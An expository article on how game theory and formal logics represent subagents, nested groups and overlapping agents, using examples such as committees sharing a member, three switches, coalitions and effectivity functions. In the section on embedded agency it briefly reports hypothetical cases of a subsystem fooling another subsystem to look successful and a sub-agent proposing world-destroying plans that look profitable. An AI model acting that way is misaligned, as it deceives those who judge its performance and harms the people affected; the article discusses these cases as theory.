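# Subagents and Overlapping Agents in Game Theory and in Frame-Based Models

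## Agents inside agents and agents that share a part

In decision theory and game theory, an agent is whatever a model treats as choosing freely among options. It is usually one person or one firm, but the definition allows any size, and many things that people describe as agents contain other agents. For example, a company chooses its suppliers, and a department inside the company chooses its own staff. The department is a subagent of the company, and the company is the department's superagent. Two agents can also share a part without either containing the other. Game theory has some tools for these cases, and since about 2020 researchers have proposed several new formal languages for them. The common problem is how to treat a group and its members, or two groups with a common member, all as agents in one model.

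Perhaps the simplest example of a subagent is a player on a football team. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* (2020), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant treats the player as a subagent of the whole team: the player decides where to run, and the team plays as a unit against other teams. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a corporation with a sales department, a finance department and a personal assistant who works in sales. Sales and the corporation as a whole each have the assistant as a subagent, while finance does not. Two agents can also share a part without either containing the other, as when one professor sits on a university's hiring and budget committees and each committee has members the other lacks. If the professor has one free afternoon this week and must choose which committee's report to write, that choice is part of what both committees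 do.

Two agents can be separate, nested or overlapping. They are separate if they have no part in common, as with sales and finance when nobody works in both. They are nested if one contains the other, and they overlap if they share a part. Read literally, the definition of overlap also covers nested agents, because the assistant is part of the sales department and, in a limiting sense, part of herself. This is harmless, but picking out cases like the two committees requires a further condition. Garrabrant gives a looser list in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020): one agent may look like a subagent of another, or the two may look like independent players in a game, or like "agents in more complicated relationships". The two committees fall into the last category.

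Philosophers call the study of parts and wholes mereology. Most of their theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003), start from three principles: everything is part of itself, a part of a part is a part of the whole, and no two distinct things are parts of each other. Philosophers disagree about whether players are parts of their team in this sense. Some count groups as genuine wholes. Others think membership is a different relation, and some of them point out that a goalkeeper's fingers are part of the goalkeeper, and the goalkeeper is part of the team, yet the fingers don't seem to be part of the team.

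A modeller can avoid this dispute by fixing at the start which things make choices, for example players but not fingers. An agent is then one or more of these choosers taken together, and one agent is part of another when all of its choosers are among the other's. This settles the cases above, but somebody has to decide what the basic choosers are, and whether two agents overlap can depend on how finely the modeller divides up the choosing. Suppose the professor casts one vote on hiring and an unrelated vote on the budget. A modeller could list the two votes as two choosers, and then the committees would share nothing. No such split is possible in the case of the one free afternoon.

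### Options, circumstances and worlds

Decision theorists usually write a choice as a table, or matrix. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses the example of someone who wonders whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean:

| | Seaworthy boat | Unseaworthy boat |
|---|---|---|
| **Sail for a year** | A year afloat, and the boat comes through undamaged | A year afloat, but storms damage the boat |
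| **Stay at home** | The usual life | The usual life |

The rows are the agent's options. The columns are the circumstances, which are conditions that affect the outcome but that the agent does not control. Each cell holds the outcome of one option under one circumstance. This layout has been standard since the statistician Leonard Savage's work of 1954.

The table shows only what could happen. To work out what the agent should do, we also need probabilities and utilities, which measure how much the agent wants each outcome. Thoma assigns a utility of 200 to life on an undamaged boat, 20 to life on a damaged boat, and 100 to life as usual. If the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, sailing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the agent should sail. If the chance is below four in nine, the agent should stay. Most questions about agents inside agents already arise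 with the table alone, before anyone specifies utilities or probabilities.

Three of the terms need a slightly wider meaning than the boat example suggests. An agent's environment is everything in the model that the agent does not choose, including other people as well as the weather. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the columns of such a matrix can stand for other agents and their acts. A world is one complete outcome, the content of one cell, where "complete" is relative to the model. Savage wanted a description of an outcome to cover "everything that might happen to the person", and Thoma admits that her own table falls hopelessly short of this. It leaves out money, for example, which matters to anyone planning a year at sea. In practice, people reason with coarse worlds that keep only a few distinctions.

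In the football player's matrix, the rows are the things the player might do, and the columns cover everything else that affects the match, including the other ten players on the same side. Garrabrant treats the teammates this way, as the player's local environment. If the team is the agent instead, the teammates move from the columns to the rows. Each row then specifies what all eleven players do, and the columns cover only rival teams, referees and so on. With two options per player, the player's matrix has two rows and the team's has 2¹¹, or 2,048. Both matrices describe the same match and the same set of possible worlds.

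A teammate is part of the environment in one table and part of the agent in the next, and neither table is wrong. This is a bit strange if one thinks of "agent" and "environment" as two kinds of thing. It seems better to treat the division between rows and columns as the modeller's choice, and then to ask which divisions are possible for the same set of worlds and how the resulting agents are related.

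### Three switches and two committees

A very small example is enough to show all three relations. Ann, Bo and Cy each have a switch, and each sets it to 0 or 1. Nobody sees another person's switch before setting their own, so an option is a plain setting and never a rule such as "copy Bo". A world is a triple that gives the settings in the order Ann, Bo, Cy. In the world (1, 0, 1), for instance, Ann and Cy have chosen 1 and Bo has chosen 0. There are eight worlds in all:

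(0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1).

Ann and Bo form committee P, and Bo and Cy form committee Q. An option for a committee is a setting for each of its two switches, and anyone not on the committee is part of its environment.

| Agent | Switches it sets | Options | Its environment | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | first | 2 | Bo and Cy | 4 |
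| Bo | second | 2 | Ann and Cy | 4 |
| Cy | third | 2 | Ann and Bo | 4 |
| Committee P | first and second | 4 | Cy | 2 |
| Committee Q | second and third | 4 | Ann | 2 |
| All three together | all | 8 | nobody | 1 |

In every line, the number of options times the number of circumstances is eight, because each line splits the same eight worlds between an agent and the rest. Ann and Bo are separate agents, and so are P and Cy. Bo is nested in both P and Q. P and Q overlap because they share Bo, while Ann is only on P and Cy is only on Q.

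In this reference's working definition, two agents overlap *nontrivially* when the part they share makes a choice that matters and neither agent contains the other. A choice matters if, with everyone else's choices held fixed, changing it can change which world results. P and Q overlap nontrivially. Bo's choice matters because, with Ann and Cy both at 0, Bo decides between (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

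The definition requires that neither agent contain the other, which excludes nested pairs such as Bo and P. Calling such a pair "overlapping" would add nothing to saying that one is inside the other. The definition also requires that the shared part have a choice that matters, which excludes idle shared parts. For example, if two committees share a secretary who attends every meeting but has no say in anything, each committee could decide exactly as before if the secretary left.

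An idle part can also result from a coarse description. If we change the example so that a world records only Ann's switch and Cy's, four worlds remain and Bo's setting no longer makes a difference to any of them. The overlap of P and Q becomes trivial, although Bo still sits on both committees and flips a switch. We therefore have to settle both the division into choosers and the level of detail before we can answer the question about overlap.

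The example deliberately leaves out preferences, so Bo's interests can't yet clash with a committee's. It also leaves out voting rules and chairpersons. Committee P can choose any of the four combinations of its two switches, as if Ann and Bo could always agree on one and carry it out. Real committees can rarely do this, but modellers usually make the same idealisation when they treat a group as a single agent. It also makes the difficulty with P and Q easy to see. A game in the standard form lets every player choose independently, but P and Q can't both choose the setting of Bo's switch independently.

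### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

Much of the recent interest in this subject comes from the separate problem of how an agent can be part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of that problem, starts with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, since he isn't in the game. Emmy "is playing real life". Her environment contains her, so it is bigger than any model she could store, and her action is itself a fact about that environment.

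The standard theoretical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised around 2000. AIXI sends an action to its environment, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. It weighs every environment that a computer program could generate and picks actions with a high expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and Hutter has since accepted much the same description. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the rule by which it acts. They also make the comparison with a video game.

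Demski and Garrabrant give four properties of an embedded agent, which they say are closely connected: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to the rest of the environment. The last property leads to subagents. Alexei, their example of an agent that isn't embedded, can treat himself as indivisible, but Emmy, their embedded agent, has parts, and some of them may be agents with aims of their own.

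Demski and Garrabrant's examples are mostly of nesting. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a sub-agent that only tries to make money, and the sub-agent might then propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world. An agent that builds houses needs a helper that cares about stairs in the context of houses, not one that cares only about stairs. But giving the helper the complete goal would put a second house-builder inside the first, and the problem would be no smaller. In a third example, one subsystem wants accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well things are going. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to fool the first than to do well. Demski and Garrabrant call this a straw design and concede that treating the two subsystems as separate agents isn't very realistic. The example shows what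 could go wrong in a mind or machine divided this way, but doesn't establish that minds or machines are. Stating the worry precisely would take a model that treats both the whole and its parts as agents.

Another of their cases comes closer to overlap. Two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whether the first robot should act as if its decision controls both may depend on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". It is unclear how many agents there are in this case, so listing the robots as two agents would assume an answer without justifying it.

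Garrabrant recalls that drafts of *Embedded Agency* used the word "subagent" in the titles of two sections, one on parts that work at cross purposes and one on an agent that builds its successor. His later formal definition is as broad, and even counts a person who has given up an option as a subagent of that person before they gave it up.

A model can place agents inside their world without placing any agent inside another. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds AIXI so that the agent's hypotheses are about whole universes that include the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies can then have reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each would do better by defecting whatever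 the other did. Meulemans and colleagues say that this addresses some of Demski and Garrabrant's problems but leaves others open, including how an agent can safely modify itself. Their main convergence result for these rebuilt agents concerns N of them interacting in a common environment, each with its own policy. All N agents are part of the universe, but a team made up of some of them is not counted as another agent.

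## Why a game cannot list a group beside its members

Game theory also starts from a list of separate agents, with no entry for a team made up of some of them. Garrabrant sees this as a limitation. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he writes that game theorists can separate an agent from the rest of the world but have no way to represent "nontrivial agents that intersect other agents". He makes the remark in passing, to motivate his own theory, and doesn't define "nontrivial" or say which part of game theory he means. He is right about the most familiar kind of game, if nontrivial overlap is defined as above.

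### The normal-form game

A normal-form game has four ingredients:

- a set N of players, numbered 1 to n;
- for each player i, a set Sᵢ of strategies;
- a rule g that gives a world for every strategy profile, that is, for every way of taking one strategy from each player;
- for each player i, a utility function uᵢ that gives a number for every world.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) combines the last two into payoff functions that map profiles directly to numbers. It helps to keep them separate here, because the problem with groups concerns the worlds and does not depend on anyone's preferences.

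In the three-switch example the players are Ann, Bo and Cy, each strategy set is {0, 1}, and the rule g puts the three settings side by side. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles, one for each world. To add utilities to the example, suppose that all three people want their switches to match, and prefer matching at 1 to matching at 0. Each person gets a utility of 2 in the world (1, 1, 1), 1 in (0, 0, 0), and 0 in the other six.

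A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, s* is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy sᵢ in Sᵢ,

uᵢ(g(s*)) ≥ uᵢ(g(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ)),

where s*₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu’s social equilibrium existence theorem* (2015), use the example of driving to work. If everyone else keeps to the right, you had better do so too, and so everybody's driving on the right is an equilibrium. With the switches, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are equilibria. In each of the other six worlds one person is out of step with the other two and gains by falling in line. (Players may also randomise, and Nash proved that every finite game then has at least one equilibrium. Plain settings are enough for what follows.)

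Anything outside N has no strategies and no utility function. According to *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012), the players' individual decisions determine the outcome, "sometimes in conjunction with chance". So a non-player can enter the game as a chance event, such as the weather, or as part of the rule that turns profiles into worlds. In either role it pursues nothing, so a modeller who wants it to have a goal must add it to N.

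In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Arrow and Debreu (1954) described an economy in which prices had to respond to supply and demand, although no firm or consumer set them. They therefore added a fictitious participant who chooses the prices and whose payoff is the value of excess demand at those prices. This participant gains by raising the price of whatever is scarce. Adding it caused no conflict because nobody else on the list of participants chose prices. Adding committee P to a list that already includes Ann and Bo would cause a conflict, because Ann and Bo already choose everything that P would choose.

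### Three assumptions that a group and its member cannot both meet

The argument needs three assumptions about normal-form games:

1. The list of players comes first, and nothing later in the model adds to it.
2. Every combination of strategies leads to a world.
3. Any player can change strategy while all the others keep theirs.

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A course in game theory*, call the player the "basic entity" of all game-theoretic models and define the set of players before specifying what anyone can do. They also allow a player to be a group of individuals making a decision. Even a large group can therefore be a player, and Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate equilibrium with General Motors, Ford and Chrysler as three players who choose models, quantities and prices.

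Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, assumes in his definition of a game that every combination of the players' strategies is possible. Each profile has a definite set of payments, and the profiles make up a "product space". Nash's existence proof relies on this assumption. It takes a profile, finds each player's best replies to the others, and combines those replies into new profiles. An equilibrium is a profile that can come out of this procedure unchanged. If the players' separately chosen replies could not always be combined, the procedure would sometimes produce no profile.

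The definition of equilibrium depends on what a player could gain with the others' strategies "held fixed", so it requires that one strategy can change at a time. This requirement follows from the assumption that every combination of strategies is possible. It is listed separately because some generalised games drop that assumption but still allow one-at-a-time changes in a restricted form.

Each of Garrabrant's matrices also assumes independence. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 podcast interview, he explains that treating the agent's options and the environment's options as a product means imagining that one could change either independently of the other. His theory differs from a game in allowing many matrices for the same worlds.

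Now suppose that a modeller lists General Motors and adds its truck division as a fourth player. If General Motors' strategy already says how many trucks to build, there is a profile in which General Motors builds 10,000 trucks and its truck division builds 20,000 of the same trucks. No world matches that description, so the rule g cannot assign a world to that profile, and the model isn't a normal-form game.

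### Counting the contradictions

The switches let us count the failures. If the players are Ann and committee P, and we ignore Cy's switch for now, Ann has two strategies and P has four, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 combinations. Each of P's strategies is written with Ann's setting first and Bo's second.

| | P: (0, 0) | P: (0, 1) | P: (1, 0) | P: (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: 0** | possible | possible | contradiction | contradiction |
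| **Ann: 1** | contradiction | contradiction | possible | possible |

In four of the eight combinations, Ann and P set Ann's switch in opposite ways. Adding Cy as a third player would double both numbers, so the proportion would still be one half.

Committees P and Q each have four strategies, so there are 16 combinations. The rows of the next table give P's settings for Ann and Bo, and the columns give Q's settings for Bo and Cy. A dash marks a combination in which P and Q set Bo differently.

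| | Q: (0, 0) | Q: (0, 1) | Q: (1, 0) | Q: (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P: (0, 0)** | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | – | – |
| **P: (0, 1)** | – | – | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| **P: (1, 0)** | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | – | – |
| **P: (1, 1)** | – | – | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

Each of the eight worlds appears exactly once, and the other eight cells are empty. Nash's definition requires each item in a profile to belong to a different player, but Bo's setting would have to belong to two players.

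The empty cells also leave the test for equilibrium undefined for some deviations. At (0, 0, 0), P and Q both play (0, 0), and the test is whether P would gain by changing its strategy while Q keeps its own. P has three other strategies. Moving to (1, 0) changes only Ann's switch and leads to the world (1, 0, 0), so it is an ordinary deviation. Moving to (0, 1) or (1, 1) changes Bo's switch, which is also part of Q's strategy. If Q keeps its strategy, the two committees contradict each other about Bo, and if Bo's switch does move, Q's strategy has changed too.

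Ann is even more restricted when the game lists her beside P. Her only other strategy always contradicts P's current one, so she can never deviate while P's strategy stays fixed, although she could always flip her switch in the game with Ann, Bo and Cy.

### Rules for settling disagreements

A modeller is free to choose the rule g, and could fill the empty cells by adding a clause for what happens to Bo's switch when P and Q disagree. The result would be a valid normal-form game, but at least one of the players would no longer be the committee we started with.

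If P gets its way whenever the committees disagree about Bo's switch, Q has no influence over that switch and so has no more power than Cy alone. If Bo's switch stays at 0 unless both committees set it to 1, each committee can veto a 1 but neither can bring one about by itself, whereas P was supposed to be able to choose any of its four combinations. If a coin toss settles disagreements, neither committee can be sure of getting either setting.

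No normal-form game can give two players full control of the same switch, whatever rule it uses to match combinations of strategies to worlds. Suppose P has a strategy that puts Bo's switch at 1 whatever anyone else does, and Q has one that puts it at 0 whatever anyone else does. Every combination of strategies leads to a world, so there is a world in which P and Q play these two strategies. In that world Bo's switch is at both 1 and 0, which is impossible. This argument doesn't depend on writing the strategies as pairs of settings, and it also applies to Ann and P with Ann's switch.

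A game with a rule for disagreements can describe two committees that send Bo instructions, where the rule represents how Bo handles conflicting orders. That may be exactly what a modeller needs if the hiring and budget committees both want the professor's free afternoon. But the committees are then outside Bo, competing for influence over him, and Bo is passive and no longer listed as a player.

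### Listing only the smallest choosers

The modeller can avoid this problem by not listing committees as players. If the players are Ann, Bo and Cy, all eight combinations are possible, everyone can deviate, and a committee is a set of players. This works well for many purposes, but it requires everyone to agree on a set of indivisible choosers. As the case of the professor with two unrelated votes showed, the choice of this set can determine whether two committees overlap.

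There may also be no single set that is right for every purpose. In a footnote to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant says he suspects that we shouldn't treat the world as dividing into one "true" set of variables, but that he won't try to justify this. Some divisions of a set of worlds have no common refinement, a problem that comes up again with factored spaces. The example with three people and three switches doesn't have this problem, so supporting the objection would require a less tidy example.

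The other drawback appears even in the switches example. In the game with Ann, Bo and Cy as players, (0, 0, 0) is an equilibrium because anyone who moves alone to 1 gets nothing. Yet all three would rather be at (1, 1, 1). If the modeller lists the three together as one player, that player has eight strategies, compares all eight worlds, and chooses (1, 1, 1). Only the list of players differs between the two games. A game that lists only the smallest choosers leaves out the group, for which (0, 0, 0) is a mistake because it could choose (1, 1, 1) instead.

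Anyone can recover the group's options from that game by combining the members' strategies. Nash equilibrium doesn't take these options into account because its definition considers only one player's change at a time. (Game theorists have other definitions that do consider joint changes, and these belong with coalitions.) The group's aims are harder to recover. Here everyone has the same utility, so it is natural to give the group that utility too. But if Ann wanted the switches to match and Bo wanted them to differ, the game would not determine what committee P wants.

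This matters for philosophers' work on the independence thesis, which, as Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, holds that rational agents might form irrational groups and that irrational agents might form rational ones. One way to test the thesis is to check whether learning strategies that succeed for isolated individuals still succeed in a group. Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks found that they can fail. In work of this kind, a group counts as rational if all its members are successful, and the group has no actions of its own. Garrabrant and colleagues would rather apply one standard, such as whether an agent maximises expected utility, to both the group and its members, which requires the group to have a set of options.

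Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences, gives a group its own preference. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this preference ranks the same alternatives as the members' preferences. A group's options, however, can be quite different from a member's. For example, the group P has four options, while its member Ann has two.

### Letting one player's options depend on another's

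A more technical reply keeps both committees on the list and forbids the contradictions. In an ordinary game, what a player can do never depends on what the others do, which Dasgupta and Maskin call "a serious limitation". Their example is a supermarket shopper who has to stay within her budget. What she can afford depends on her employer and on prices, which depend on everyone else.

The economist Gérard Debreu removed this limitation in *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952), which lets the actions of all the other players determine the subset of strategies from which each player may choose. Player i's feasible strategies form a subset γᵢ(s₋ᵢ) of Sᵢ, which can vary with the others' strategies s₋ᵢ. A social equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is feasible and no player can gain by switching alone to another feasible strategy. J. B. Rosen's 1965 paper on concave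 games treats the special case in which a single constraint binds all the players jointly.

The committees need a joint constraint that requires the players, P and Q, to agree on Bo's switch. If Q currently has Bo at 0, then P may choose only (0, 0) or (1, 0). The constraint rules out the eight contradictory cells. Arrow and Debreu define payoffs for every combination, including infeasible ones, but the modeller can write any number in the contradictory cells because the constraint keeps both committees from moving there.

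The drawback is that neither committee can change Bo's switch alone. P can't change it while Q stays put, because P would then disagree with Q, and the same holds for Q. So whatever the setting is, no unilateral deviation can change it.

The constraint distorts the matching game by adding two equilibria. Suppose both committees have the same utility as everyone else, and consider the world (0, 1, 0), where everyone gets 0. With Ann, Bo and Cy as players, Bo would flip his switch and everyone would get 1. With P and Q as players under the constraint, P can change only Ann's switch and Q can change only Cy's, and neither change makes all three match. So (0, 1, 0) is a social equilibrium, as is (1, 0, 1), which brings the total from two to four. In both new equilibria, the model predicts that Bo's switch stays where it is, even though he belongs to both committees and both want to move it to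 the same position.

Listing every agent as a player makes things worse. Suppose that Ann, Bo, Cy, P and Q are all players and that everyone has to agree about every switch. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 combinations, of which eight are consistent. In each of those eight, every switch appears in the strategies of at least two players, so no player can change a switch alone. All eight are therefore equilibria whatever the players want, and equilibrium no longer rules out any consistent combination.

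Debreu designed his theory for other cases, so this isn't a defect in it. In Arrow and Debreu's economy, other participants' choices constrain only consumers. Firms choose their production plans, and the fictitious market participant chooses prices, without any restriction from the others. A change in prices can alter what a consumer can afford, but no two participants ever have to choose the same thing. P and Q, however, share a single switch, and neither can change its setting unless the other does too. That would be the right model for a safe that opens only when two people turn their keys together, but Bo can flip his one switch by himself.

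Debreu's existence theorem requires strategy sets without gaps, so it doesn't cover switches, which have no settings between 0 and 1. Replacing the switches with dials would meet that requirement. P and Q would then be fixed at the number on Bo's dial.

Garrabrant's claim therefore holds for a single normal-form game that lists both agents, each with all of its options, but it doesn't yet follow for game theory as a whole. A modeller can write one game for Ann, Bo and Cy, another for P and Cy, and a third for Ann and Q, all with the same eight worlds. Each is a proper game, although none records that Bo in the first game is part of P in the second and part of Q in the third. Other models include the possible joint actions of groups among their starting points. Osborne and Rubinstein devote the last part of their book to these models and reject the view that games between individual players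 are more "basic". Nash introduced his theory by contrasting it with the earlier one of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which analyses the coalitions that players can form.

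## What coalitions, teams and successive selves can represent

A coalition is any set of players who act together, and von Neumann and Morgenstern built their 1944 theory around coalitions. Since then, game theorists and logicians have also modeled two people as one player, or one person as several. These approaches differ in their smallest unit, in whether a group has aims of its own, and in whether two groups can share a member.

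### What a coalition is worth

A coalitional game consists of a set N of players and a function v that gives a number v(S) for every coalition S, from single players up to N itself. v(S) is the most the members of S can earn together, usually in money they can divide as they like. The smallest units are still individual players, but the game can now include overlapping groups. Ann, Bo and Cy can form seven coalitions, counting those with one member, and v has a value for each, including P and Q.

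However, v leaves out what the coalitions do. Suppose the utilities in the matching game (2 each for matching at 1, and 1 each for matching at 0) are money, and a coalition's value is what it can guarantee, without randomising, whatever the others do. Then v is 0 for P, because Cy can always prevent a match, and it is also 0 for every other coalition of one or two people. For all three together, v is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Many games without switches have the same v, so nobody could work out from v that P and Q both need Bo's switch.

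Models in which players decide which coalitions to form usually restrict overlap again. The outcome is a coalition structure, which divides the players into disjoint coalitions. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) allows coalitions to overlap, since people often work on several tasks at once. In its model, each player has one unit of a resource, such as time or money, and a coalition is a list of contributions (r₁, …, rₙ), each between 0 and 1. The function v gives a value for every such list. Players may form several coalitions at once, provided that no player's contributions add up to more than 1.

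For example, suppose three people each have two days to spare, and a task takes three days of work and pays 1. The number of tasks available is unlimited. Each task needs at least two people, so disjoint coalitions can finish only one, and the three people earn 1 in total. But if the second person spends one day with the first and one day with the third, each pair has 2 + 1 = 3 days, so the three people finish two tasks and earn 2.

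This model suits the professor on two committees if she can spend half of her free afternoon on each report. But her contributions can't add up to more than the whole afternoon, so no hour goes to both committees. If we treat the hours as the choosers, the committees share nothing, as when the professor had two unrelated votes. Bo's switch can't be divided this way, because half a share in it doesn't correspond to any setting. So the model represents the common case of people who belong to several groups and divide their contributions between them, but not a single choice that belongs to two groups.

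Overlap still makes it harder to determine which arrangements are stable. An arrangement is in the *core* if no set of players could break away and all do better. When coalitions are disjoint, players who leave one can't expect any further payoff from it. When coalitions overlap, a player can leave one and stay in another, and the player's payoff then depends on how the remaining partners react.

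Chalkiadakis and colleagues give an example with two players, which we can think of as construction companies, with 4 and 6 units of resources. A large project needs 5 units and pays 15, and a small one needs 4 units and pays 10. The companies run two large projects together. The second company puts 4 units into project A and 2 into project B, and receives 8 from A and 7 from B, or 15 in all. It could withdraw its 4 units from A and complete a small project alone for 10. If the first company retaliates by excluding it from B, it gets only 10. If B continues on the old terms, it gets 10 + 7 = 17. The arrangement is therefore stable against this move only if the first company retaliates. Chalkiadakis and colleagues define three versions of the core, which differ in what a player that withdraws resources can expect from the coalitions it still contributes to.

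In all these versions, a coalition's earnings go to its contributors, and stability depends only on their payoffs. The coalition has a value but no aims, so if the second company leaves Project B, the first company may object, but the project itself has no preference about it.

### What a coalition can force

Effectivity functions keep more of the detail. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced them in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982) to describe the power of coalitions in voting committees. An effectivity function E gives each coalition C the collection E(C) of all sets of worlds X such that C can force the outcome to lie in X. We can derive E from a normal-form game by putting X in E(C) when the members of C have a joint strategy that leads to a world in X whatever everyone else does.

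In the three-switch example, Bo can force the outcome into the set of four worlds in which his switch is at 0, or into the set of four in which it is at 1. Committee P can do better. By choosing (0, 0), it narrows the outcome to (0, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1), depending on Cy. P can also force anything that Bo can force alone, because Bo is a member, so effectivity functions handle nesting well. They also list P and Q together without contradiction. E contains what each coalition could do, and nobody has to do everything they could. (Cartesian frames have a similar notion of what an agent can ensure.)

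The contradiction would return if P and Q used their powers at the same time. The rule for combining powers is called superadditivity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) states it as follows:

E(C ∪ D) contains X ∩ Y whenever E(C) contains X, E(D) contains Y, and C ∩ D = ∅.

If two coalitions have no members in common, and one can force X while the other can force Y, then together they can force both X and Y. For example, Ann can force her switch to 1 and Q can force its switches to (0, 0), so Ann and the two members of Q can together force the world (1, 0, 0).

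The rule needs the condition C ∩ D = ∅. P can force Bo's switch to 0 and Q can force it to 1, but no world satisfies both. Without the condition, the rule would imply that Ann, Bo and Cy can together force an outcome in the empty set, which another standard rule forbids. The unrestricted rule would fail even with C and D both equal to {Bo}, because Bo alone can force the switch to 0 and can also force it to 1.

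The same thing happens in real voting bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1973. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. France, Germany and Italy had exactly 12 between them, and so did France, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. In the entry's model, either coalition can force a yes or a no, but the two can't force opposite results at once because they share France and Germany. Any two coalitions with at least 12 votes each must share a member, because there are only 17 votes in total. Superadditivity therefore never applies to two winning coalitions.

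Luxembourg, for example, was an idle member in votes on proposals from the Commission. These needed 12 votes, and all the other countries had an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never bring a coalition up to 12. Any overlap consisting of Luxembourg alone would therefore have been trivial. Other proposals also needed the support of at least four countries, so Luxembourg could turn France, Germany and Italy into a winning coalition by joining them.

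*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly 2002) presents coalition logic, a formal language built on effectivity functions. The formula [C]φ means that coalition C can bring about φ. Superadditivity becomes the rule that [C]φ and [D]ψ together imply [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), again for disjoint C and D. The restriction to disjoint coalitions is still standard, and *Beyond Ability* (2026), a paper in this tradition, keeps it.

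Pauly also tried to show that every effectivity function satisfying a short list of rules comes from some normal-form game. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, found that this fails for some functions with infinitely many outcomes, and supplied the missing condition. The construction of the game starts with overlapping groups and removes the overlap. As part of a strategy, each player names a choice for every coalition they belong to, so Bo names one for P and another for Q. A procedure then puts all three players in one group and splits them according to what they named for that group. It repeats this within each part until the members of every part agree.

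If Ann and Bo name the same choice for the group of three and Cy names a different one, Cy acts alone. If Ann and Bo also agree on a choice for P, then P acts as a unit and Bo's choice for Q has no effect. With other strategies Bo could end up in Q instead, but he can never be in both P and Q.

Effectivity functions also give a better account of the matching game than Nash equilibrium does. With them, an outcome is in the core if no coalition can force a set of worlds that every member strictly prefers to it. The three together can force (1, 1, 1), so (0, 0, 0) is not in the core, and (1, 1, 1) is the only world that is. But this test still uses only the members' own preferences. In the earlier case where Ann wants the switches to match and Bo wants them to differ, P could never block any outcome because no change would please both, and the core does not show what P itself wants.

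### What a group actually does

Coalition logic concerns what groups could do, but praise and blame depend more on what they actually did, and there the relation between a group and its subgroups is less obvious. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, complains that most earlier logics of action went to one of two extremes. When a group brings something about, in some of these logics every larger group that contains it also counts as bringing it about, and in others no larger group does. Neither extreme fits ordinary judgements about, say, a gang and its members.

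Troquard instead explains a group's action by the help its subgroups give one another. One party successfully assists another to achieve φ if the second tries to achieve φ and the first ensures that, if the second tries, φ happens. When three people lift a piano, each assists the other two as a pair. Each person belongs to two of these pairs, and the logic allows this overlap. The modeller decides which patterns of assistance count. Every member of the group must take part in the pattern, but the whole group can't be one of the parties, because then the explanation would be circular.

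The logic ultimately reduces group action to individual action. The three people lift the piano together if all three try, and each of them makes it the case that the piano goes up if the other two try. A group tries to do something only if every member tries, which Troquard admits is arguably too simple. P tries for a 0 on Bo's switch if Ann and Bo both try for it, and Q tries for a 1 if Bo and Cy both try for it. Oddly, no axiom prevents Bo from trying for both, so both committees can be trying at once. They can't both succeed, because whatever a group brings about is true. The logic can therefore describe the conflict, but it places the conflict within Bo and doesn't explain how he would choose.

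### Bridge partners and team reasoning

A modeller can also make the group itself the player, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did with bridge. In their treatment, the four people at the table make up two players, each acting through two partners. A strategy for a partnership covers everything that both partners do, and the partnership's aim is clear because partners win and lose together. But a partnership is a strange sort of player. Partners can't see each other's cards, so it doesn't know in one seat what it knows in the other. The individuals are no longer players, so the model doesn't represent what North alone would gain by bidding differently. The partnerships are also disjoint, since nobody plays for both sides.

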